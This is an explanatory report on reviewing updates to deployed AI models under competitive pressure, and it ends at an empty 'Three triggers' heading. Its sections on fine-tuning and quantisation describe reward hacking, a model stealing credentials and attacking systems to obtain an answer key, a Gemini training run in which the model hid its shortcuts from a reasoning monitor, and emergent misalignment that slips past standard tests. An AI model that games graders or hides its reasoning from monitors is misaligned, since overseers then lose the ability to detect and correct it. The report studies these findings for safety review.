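# Reviewing Changes to Deployed AI Models Under Competitive Pressure

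## What can change in a live AI model, and what change management is

Change management is the procedure an organisation uses to describe, assess, test, approve, release and record a proposed change to a working system. Engineers in hazardous industries developed much of it, some of it after accidents such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, which followed a hurried temporary repair. AI developers need a similar procedure because they keep changing their models after release. A deployed model here means the model customers use, together with the instructions, filters and software through which they reach it. It may change several times a month while the name customers see stays the same.

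This report asks what a good review of a change to a live model contains, and whether developers carry it out under competitive pressure. AI companies compete partly on speed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2 as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini. At that pace, holding a release back two weeks for review costs a company money.

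### The layers of a deployed system

A question typed into ChatGPT or Claude passes through a stack of components, of which the model is only one, and the developer can change each separately. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes into changes to the model itself, changes to the system around it, and differences at the surface, such as when a chatbot and the programming interface sold under the same name behave differently. They argue that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model, although many changes happen in the system around it. A finer division makes individual cases easier to follow.

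The bottom layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Developers change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model produce its own answers, scores them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Research teams do this work, and it is usually the slowest kind of change. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each of which could combine many smaller adjustments.

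Some of these updates have narrow aims. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in March 2026 the company retrained GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Other updates matter much more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent, by the company's own measure.

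The next layer above the weights is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A product team can change it in an afternoon because it is text. In May 2025 OpenAI reworded GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would more reliably call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. Businesses that build on a model also write prompts. LinkedIn's engineers release new prompts and new rules for retrieving documents without releasing new code, according to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026).

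Such an edit is a configuration change, which alters the settings around the model but not its weights. Another setting is how long the model reasons before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time options for GPT-5.2 because users seemed to prefer faster replies. The update also accidentally shortened a third option, Extended, which OpenAI restored on 4 February.

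Safety filters are separate programs that inspect questions or answers and block some of them. Safety teams usually maintain them, sometimes to make up for a weakness in the model. A typical change makes a filter stricter, so that it blocks more harmful requests and usually more harmless ones too. The developer does not always control the filters. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure cloud service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own interface serves the same models without it.

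Routing determines which model receives a request. GPT-5's defining feature was that it could send an easy question to a quick model and a hard one to a slower model that reasons at length. Product teams adjust the routing rules as new models arrive and demand grows. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A subscriber could then start getting answers from a weaker model in the middle of a workday, even though no model had been retrained.

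The serving software runs the model on the company's hardware. Infrastructure engineers keep changing it to make answers faster and cheaper. They usually don't intend to change the content of the answers, but their work can do so anyway. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ (2025) notes that heavy demand caused none of them. Outages are easier to notice than declines in quality. In December 2025, a faulty network setting made several Claude models partly unavailable for 78 minutes before engineers reversed it, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).

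The product around all this changes fastest. It includes the app, its memory of past conversations, its tools and file uploads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries on 14 days in October 2026. Many are about matters such as payment methods, but some are about changes to the material the model works from, such as audio uploads and access to a user's mail and calendar.

A fault in the product around a model can look like a decline in the model itself. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the tool clear it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this fault and two others from the same weeks, one in a default setting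 and one in the system prompt. Because the faults began on different dates and affected different groups of users, together they looked from outside like a broad and inconsistent decline. The company at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback.

### The steps of change management

A hypothetical example shows the whole procedure. A company runs a chat assistant, and its product team wants to add one line to the system prompt: "Keep answers to three sentences unless the user asks for more." Shorter answers arrive sooner and cost less to produce.

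The team first writes down the exact wording of the change, the models and apps that will receive it, the reason for it, the expected effect (say, answers a third shorter on average) and how to undo it. Somebody then assigns the change to a risk category, which determines how much review it gets. The new line doesn't alter the model's weights and the team could delete it in minutes, which favours a light review, but it will apply to every conversation, including those about medicines and debts. The company decides to run its full set of tests but not to bring in outside testers.

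Testing relies on evaluations, which are repeatable tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. The main purpose at this point is to find regressions: things the old version did well and the new one does worse. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running each update on a fixed set of requests, so that versions stay comparable, and also on a fresh set that differs from it. It offers a simple measure, *D*, of how far behaviour has moved between one version and the next. In practice a team can estimate it by counting:

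$$D \approx \frac{\text{test requests whose outcome type changed}}{\text{all test requests}}$$

The outcome type is the kind of result a request leads to: an answer, a refusal, a handover to a human, or permission for some action. If the new prompt line changes the outcome type for 40 requests out of 1,000, *D* is 0.04, and reviewers should read those 40. Some of the changes may be improvements. But if the new line removes the warning about alcohol from an answer about painkillers, the result is still an answer, so the change adds nothing to *D*. *RADE* therefore pairs *D* with scoring of whether the content is correct.

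The company may also run an A/B test, in which some users get the changed version, the rest keep the old one, and analysts compare the results. OpenAI runs small tests of this kind after its safety checks and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But users may well give the brisk answer about painkillers a good rating, because they have no way of knowing what it left out.

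Next, someone with the authority to refuse the change, preferably not the person who proposed it, reads the test results and decides whether to approve it. If the approver wants health questions exempted, the reworded line is a new change, and the earlier test results no longer fully apply to it.

Once approved, the line goes out in stages. A canary release sends it to a small share of traffic first, perhaps one percent, to catch faults before they affect everyone. This resembles an A/B test, which compares two versions to find the better one, and a company can run both on the same users, but the purpose of a canary release is to limit damage. Engineers wait between stages because some faults take days to show.

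Meanwhile they monitor complaints, repeated questions, error rates and the number of messages the safety filters flag. If something looks wrong, they roll back to the previous version. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model, which also changed the length of answers, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Rolling back a prompt line only requires restoring the old text. New weights take longer to withdraw; OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back its overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

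Finally, the company records the wording and dates of the change, the versions affected, the test results and the approver's name. Without that record, nobody can trace a complaint that arrives six weeks later to its cause. The company may publish part of the record, for example in release notes. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" when it affects users' experience and the developer discloses nothing about it.

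### Why a model differs from ordinary software

Anthropic made a change much like the invented one in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so engineers added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. While investigating complaints, the engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a wider set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that the instruction, in combination with other prompt changes, had hurt the quality of Claude's programming, and withdrew it on 20 April.

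A reviewer could have read that line many times without finding the fault, because it concerns length and has nothing to do with programming. In ordinary software, an engineer can, at least in principle, trace which parts of a program depend on an edited line. In practice, reviews still miss faults. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning was in ordinary code, and it got past several human and automated reviews, but once engineers found it, they could locate and repair it in the code. The effect of a prompt line or a round of fine-tuning depends on billions of weights, and nobody can work it out from the edit alone, so developers have to run the changed model to see what it does.

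Even then, they may struggle to describe what they see. In a note on an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

Measurement has improved since. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), citing OpenAI's own safety document, reports that the average answer in the company's health tests shrank by about 12 percent, from 3,361 characters to 2,970. Factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures, though they stayed below those of the August model. The main health score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on a harder set of questions fell from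 27.2 to 22.8. A mental health score fell by about three points, with a standard error of roughly one point on the new result, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. Because the update changed both length and tone, it is unclear from these figures whether brevity itself caused the errors. They do show that a change aimed at style can coincide with a loss of accuracy, and that OpenAI's tests had detected the loss by the day of release.

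The new Luna was probably worse for someone with a medical question, but perhaps not for someone who wanted a quick reply without compliments. Testers can check a payroll program against the correct result for every payslip, but a chat model's developer has specified correct behaviour only in part. OpenAI publishes a long description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec. In October 2026 it removed most of the detailed rules on style so that tone could adapt to each person, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. That may suit users better, but it leaves testers with fewer fixed rules to check a new version against.

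A change can work as designed and still be a mistake. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Based on its tests, the company expected slightly less capable answers with much less waiting on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. The tests were broadly right, but Anthropic had misjudged how much quality its customers would give up for speed.

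## Why small changes can have large effects on a model's behaviour

A language model uses the same weights to write a recipe, calculate tax and refuse to help with a burglary, so training that adjusts those weights for one task can also change how the model handles the others. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change the model's behaviour.

### Training on one task changes behaviour on others

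Some of the earliest evidence concerned refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) imitated a well-meaning customer who wants a more useful model. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on two public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. After one pass through the data, both models refused less reliably, and the damage was greater for some kinds of harm than for others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other experiments in which only 100 harmless examples did severe damage. Such examples contain no toxic content for training-data filters to detect.

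According to *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), the usual explanation is that safety training changes the weights along only a few directions, and training for a new task overwrites those changes. Other researchers dispute this because they could not separate the changes that make a model safe from those that make it capable.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming answers containing security holes that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour in unrelated areas.

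The best-known figure from that work is 20 percent misaligned answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure comes from eight questions the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. GPT-4o trained on secure code showed no such change, and most of the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for teaching purposes. So the result depended on both the security holes and the context in which the model learned to write them.

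Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two to separate the effect of insecure code from the general effects of fine-tuning. They reproduced the GPT-4o result. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Both of the consistent models have more than 200 billion parameters (individual weights), and larger models tended to shift further across the whole set, with a correlation of 0.67. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the risk for the large ones that companies sell, though a dozen models provide only weak evidence of a trend.

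Evidence from a large commercial model suggests that learned cheating spreads less widely to other behaviour. At Anthropic, Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class model on 80 of the company's training environments in which they knew it could score well by cheating (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run without the company's usual precautions. In later simulations, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a reward for misbehaving, so a reviewer using ordinary alignment tests would probably have passed it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar training on open models produced consistent cheating but only patchy misalignment.

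The cause is still unsettled. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes the view that a model learns many characters, some of them untrustworthy, from the text in its initial training, and that narrow bad examples shift it towards one of the untrustworthy ones. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations each rest on a different mix of models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. The symptoms also differ, so a test written for one kind of failure could miss another. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice give directly harmful recommendations.

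Work on prevention has had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task well before misalignment appeared. Stopping at the last safe copy preserved 93 percent of the task learning on average, and at least 90 percent in five of the seven affected runs. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it in much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment, while the model still learned the task almost as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose early training data portrayed AI differently. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had behaved best before it.

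Mixing harmless examples into bad training data can make a model pass standard tests without removing the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers on these tests less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training mixture. The rate rose to 25 percent when they added a system prompt that resembled the training examples, telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, the rate with this prompt was still 22 percent.

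### Changes interact

Suppose one team had made that fine-tune and tested it in ordinary conversation, and another had later added the formatting instruction to tidy up the output. Each change could have passed its own review, because the fault appears only when the two are combined.

Statisticians call this an interaction. If $E_A$ is the effect of change A on some test score, $E_B$ the effect of change B, and $E_{AB}$ the effect of making both, the interaction is whatever the separate effects fail to predict:

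$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - (E_A + E_B)$$

Testing changes one at a time measures their separate effects, $E_A$ and $E_B$, but not their interaction, $I_{AB}$. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs and, since each change can be present or absent, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A developer that tests the original system and then each change separately covers 11 of these combinations. The 1,013 left untested include the system with all ten changes, which most customers will eventually use. A/B tests and staged releases expose some customers to other untested combinations along the way.

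Most of these interactions must be negligible, or software companies could hardly operate, but the few that matter are difficult to find. Anthropic blamed lower quality in Claude Code on the combination of the 100-word limit and other prompt changes, not the limit alone. A more serious example involves unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget sensitive information. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites experiments in which models recovered up to 83 percent of the forgotten information once researchers stored the weights at lower precision. The information would have come back even if a privacy team had verified the deletion and an infrastructure team had verified that the lower-precision model was as capable as the original.

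Retesting everything after every change would catch more of these cases, but Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, argue that it often costs too much, takes too long or requires data the developer no longer has. They propose doing the work in advance. Their method looks for a region $T$ around the current weights in which every possible setting $\theta'$ provably meets a requirement:

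$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T$$

Here $\phi$ scores how badly the model does on an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such cases, and $\delta$ is the worst average the developer will accept. If an update would take the weights outside $T$, the method moves them to the nearest point inside. With several requirements, the developer keeps the weights where the regions overlap, which handles a sequence of updates in a way that separate tests can't. The method has been demonstrated on tasks such as recognising images and classifying hate speech, where every input has a correct label. Defining $\phi$ is much harder for an honest or considerate answer, and a guarantee about weights does not cover a new system prompt.

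### Lower precision

Developers also change weights without any training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model takes up less memory and is cheaper to run. In a 4-bit copy, each weight can take only one of sixteen values, and the model shrinks to about a quarter of its original size. Engineers usually check that the copy is still capable, but this doesn't show whether it still refuses the same requests.

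Rounding can alter an answer because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the next. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a 41 percent chance of opening its reply and "Sure" a 40 percent chance. A tiny numerical error can make "Sure" the more likely opening, and the rest of the reply will probably follow from it. Refusals are especially sensitive to such errors because they depend heavily on the first few tokens. The step that picks the next token can also go wrong, as it did in one of the Claude infrastructure bugs of 2025.

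Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how quantization affects three small open models. Kaya first made 8-bit copies, which lose very little precision. Yet 65 to 93 percent of their replies differed somewhere from the original's, and the verdict on whether the model had complied with a harmful request changed for 3 to 10 percent of prompts. These verdicts changed in both directions, so the overall compliance rate hardly moved. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an update has done harm.

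Rounding to 4 bits changed the compliance rate itself in two of the three models. On 400 prompts designed to get round safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0 percent of the time at full precision and 34.8 percent after rounding. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests worded in a similar style, so the drop was not simply an improvement. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate rose when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. The original went on to produce harmful content for 18.0 percent of requests, and the 4-bit copy did so for 24.2 percent. These figures come from an automated judge. Kaya's own labels showed a larger increase, with wide uncertainty.

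The next experiment most directly tests whether the size of a change predicts its effect. Kaya shuffled the actual rounding errors among the weights, which changed their pattern but kept the total error the same. Individual shuffles moved behaviour by several points in either direction, but the average effect was almost zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depended on which weights moved and in which direction. At half strength, the real errors barely changed Llama's likelihood score, a standard check on quality, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

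Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer could rely on quality scores and skip the safety tests. The audit covered 51 pairings of six models with various storage formats. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a quantised copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher than the original on a standard measure of text quality while its refusal rate fell by 68 points, so a team looking only at the quality score would have taken it for an upgrade.

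Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones, and earlier results conflict. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews studies in which moderate quantisation made models harder to manipulate, and one in which larger models behaved more consistently than small ones across methods. I would guess that small changes affect frontier models less.

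### When the score improves and the behaviour gets worse

Developers train models to score well on things they can measure, and a model's score can rise while it gets worse at what the developer wanted. For example, training on users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

Google disclosed a clear example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. Taking a shortcut here means satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any production model.

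Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that shortcut-related language in the reasoning fell by 61 percent over the course of the run. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But the report also shows that features of the finished solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

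The model could reduce the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, but only the second let it keep the points that shortcuts earned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the amount of shortcut-related language stayed about the same. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop writing about shortcuts.

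Google already knew of this danger. According to its report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against the systems that monitor a model's reasoning because doing so could make the reasoning useless as evidence. The penalty still affected the reasoning in this run. Black and colleagues found a similar effect with a much more ordinary setting, a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training. Their model still learned to cheat under this penalty, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

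### How often updates do harm

Most updates probably do no noticeable harm. The cases so far come from researchers who were looking for failures, so they could make updates seem riskier than they are. Developers change their products far more often than they publish incident reports. This is weak evidence, since companies choose which incidents to report and users miss many faults, but if severe failures were common, users would probably complain more often.

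Comparisons of finished models also show less damage than the laboratory experiments might suggest. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 models fine-tuned for medicine with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical model broke safety rules less often in seven of the pairs, and the overall difference across all 14 could be due to chance. But the results varied widely between models. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the originals, the Aloe models were less safe, and Google's large MedGemma model was safer while its small one was less safe.

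Users who depend on one particular behaviour care less about a model's average performance than about whether their own task still works. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reviews research on updates by model providers and concludes that these updates frequently break prompts that customers relied on, even when overall scores go up, though it gives no figure for how often this happens.

Small changes are difficult to review partly because their effects on safety are hard to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, scored as safer than the original on one safety test and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned copies of two models, whose measured safety varied, often substantially, with details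 such as the random seed and the number of passes through the data. A model's responses can also vary without any update. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 14.3 percent of 876 harmful prompts fell below the paper's threshold for a stable response when only the random seed and a setting that controls the randomness of word choice changed.

The number of updates is also unknown. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to count them from outside. The researchers sent a tiny request every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and watched for shifts in the probabilities that the models assigned to their first token. In just over four months, they detected 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. Nearly all involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay fixed. When the researchers asked some of the providers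 what had happened, two replied that they could not share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a change but not whether it did harm.

To calculate how often changes cause harm, someone would need a full list of changes, including the harmless ones, and results from the same tests before and after each. Outsiders can't compile that list because, as Abraham and Bucknall note, developers often change deployed models without telling users. One overall rate might not be much use anyway, because the rate can differ between methods. In Kadadekar's audit, seven of the 11 copies made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, lost refusals while their quality held up. None of the 22 copies in the four more precise formats of a third family, GGUF, did so.

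## Deciding which changes need a full review

A full review of a changed model can take weeks, and developers change their systems several times a month. A single team doing two-week reviews one after another could finish only 26 in a year. Developers could keep up if they reviewed only new models, but then they would not have reviewed the flattering update to GPT-4o, the 100-word limit in Claude Code or any switch to lower precision. They therefore have to sort changes into those that get the full set of tests and perhaps outside scrutiny, those that get a short test, and those that are only logged.

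A company has to decide how large a change's effect must be to require a full review, and which earlier version of the model to measure that effect against. Company policies and laws mostly set the threshold with an adjective such as "significant" or "material", and people inside the company then decide what the adjective covers.

### The companies' own rules

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out when they will test a model for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An update that makes a chatbot flattering or careless about medicines falls outside that definition, so the company can catch it only through its ordinary product rules. Companies rarely publish those rules.

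Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly". The risks covered are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and the automation of research.

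In the April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. Later that year, it extended the comparison to any model whose risks it has analysed in a public document, including a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). A short analysis in a system card can therefore raise the threshold for a full review of the next model. Models without a published analysis don't raise the threshold, so a series of small, unanalysed improvements should eventually require a published analysis.

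Changes to safeguards follow a looser rule. Anthropic commits either to keep its protections in line with the latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. So the public could learn of a weaker filter months after it took effect.

Earlier versions of the policy set numerical triggers for a new assessment. From 2023 until a rewrite in February 2026, one trigger was fourfold growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, so doubling both would reach the threshold. The first policy also called for new tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it once finished these tests three days late. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests of lower quality.

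OpenAI's framework sets fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The framework applies whenever a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a threshold and the existing safeguards report doesn't cover the resulting risks. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as opening it to fine-tuning, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

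Incremental updates are harder to classify. OpenAI's framework covers them, along with distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's answers), when they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But someone has to test an update to discover an unexpected increase, and OpenAI promises its standard tests only for models the framework already covers.

A footnote goes further, saying that models OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantises from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless the company has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. In the previous section's experiments, fine-tuning and quantisation damaged refusals without any such rise. The exemption is still reasonable for catastrophic risks, because weakening the refusals of a model that can't help build a weapon adds little danger. That reasoning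 fails for models above the threshold, where refusals are one of the safeguards. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since mid-2025, so the footnote doesn't exempt versions derived from them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability levels. In the September 2025 version, the company committed to assessing risk for the first external release of a frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The February 2025 version described an "alert threshold", a level at which a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If the dangerous level is 70 points on a test and models gain up to 10 points between rounds, an alert threshold of 60 allows for gains from changes that nobody has reviewed yet.

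All three companies mainly look for models that have become more capable. The companies' triggers are much less specific about a model that keeps the same abilities but becomes less honest, less cautious or easier to manipulate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. It criticised most companies for using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. The scores measure only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice, and several have revised their frameworks since.

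### The law on modified models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The strictest rules on systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

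Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) interprets this to mean that a system legally remains the same system as long as it changes within the limits set by the assessment. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

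The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same idea for medical software, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still catches at least 92 percent of the strokes in a fixed test set. Retraining it to look for tumours would need a new application.

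This arrangement suits a chat model less well, because the model has thousands of uses and its tasks often have no single correct answer. Its developer can list the kinds of update it will make, but not all the behaviour that must stay the same. The arrangement could still work for narrow, recurring changes. For instance, a company might approve in advance any move to a cheaper storage format that keeps both quality and refusal rates within set limits.

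Under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, a company can become responsible for someone else's model by modifying it. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, the company becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most powerful class of models.

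Hardly any customer will reach the one-third threshold. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand programming examples made it misaligned, using only a tiny fraction of the computing power of its original training. OpenAI and Anthropic also can't use the threshold to decide when to re-evaluate their own updates, because the guidelines count a developer's later training as part of the same model's life. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and doesn't cover many changes to the software around the model.

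The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, does cover a developer's own updates. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most powerful models submit a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. It must also provide an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

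OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets these duties, lists the exceptions. OpenAI will not consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could matter a good deal because OpenAI releases models so often. It does little harm if OpenAI soon retires the old model, but more if customers keep using it. OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to find out whether it needs a new report or further safeguards.

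In the United States, individual states set the main rules. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

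The legislature did not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its framework under this law, contains no such test, though a passage on the EU's rules refers to capabilities that "materially change". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are harder to prove when the framework is less specific.

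New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a test for AI used by government agencies, based on the decisions people receive. An agency would have to go through a new legal process when an update to its system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. Suppose a benefits office updates its model, and the model starts recommending that the office reject a group of claims it used to recommend approving. The office has in effect changed who is eligible, even if the model is no more capable and the engineers changed only a few words of its prompt.

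### Three triggers

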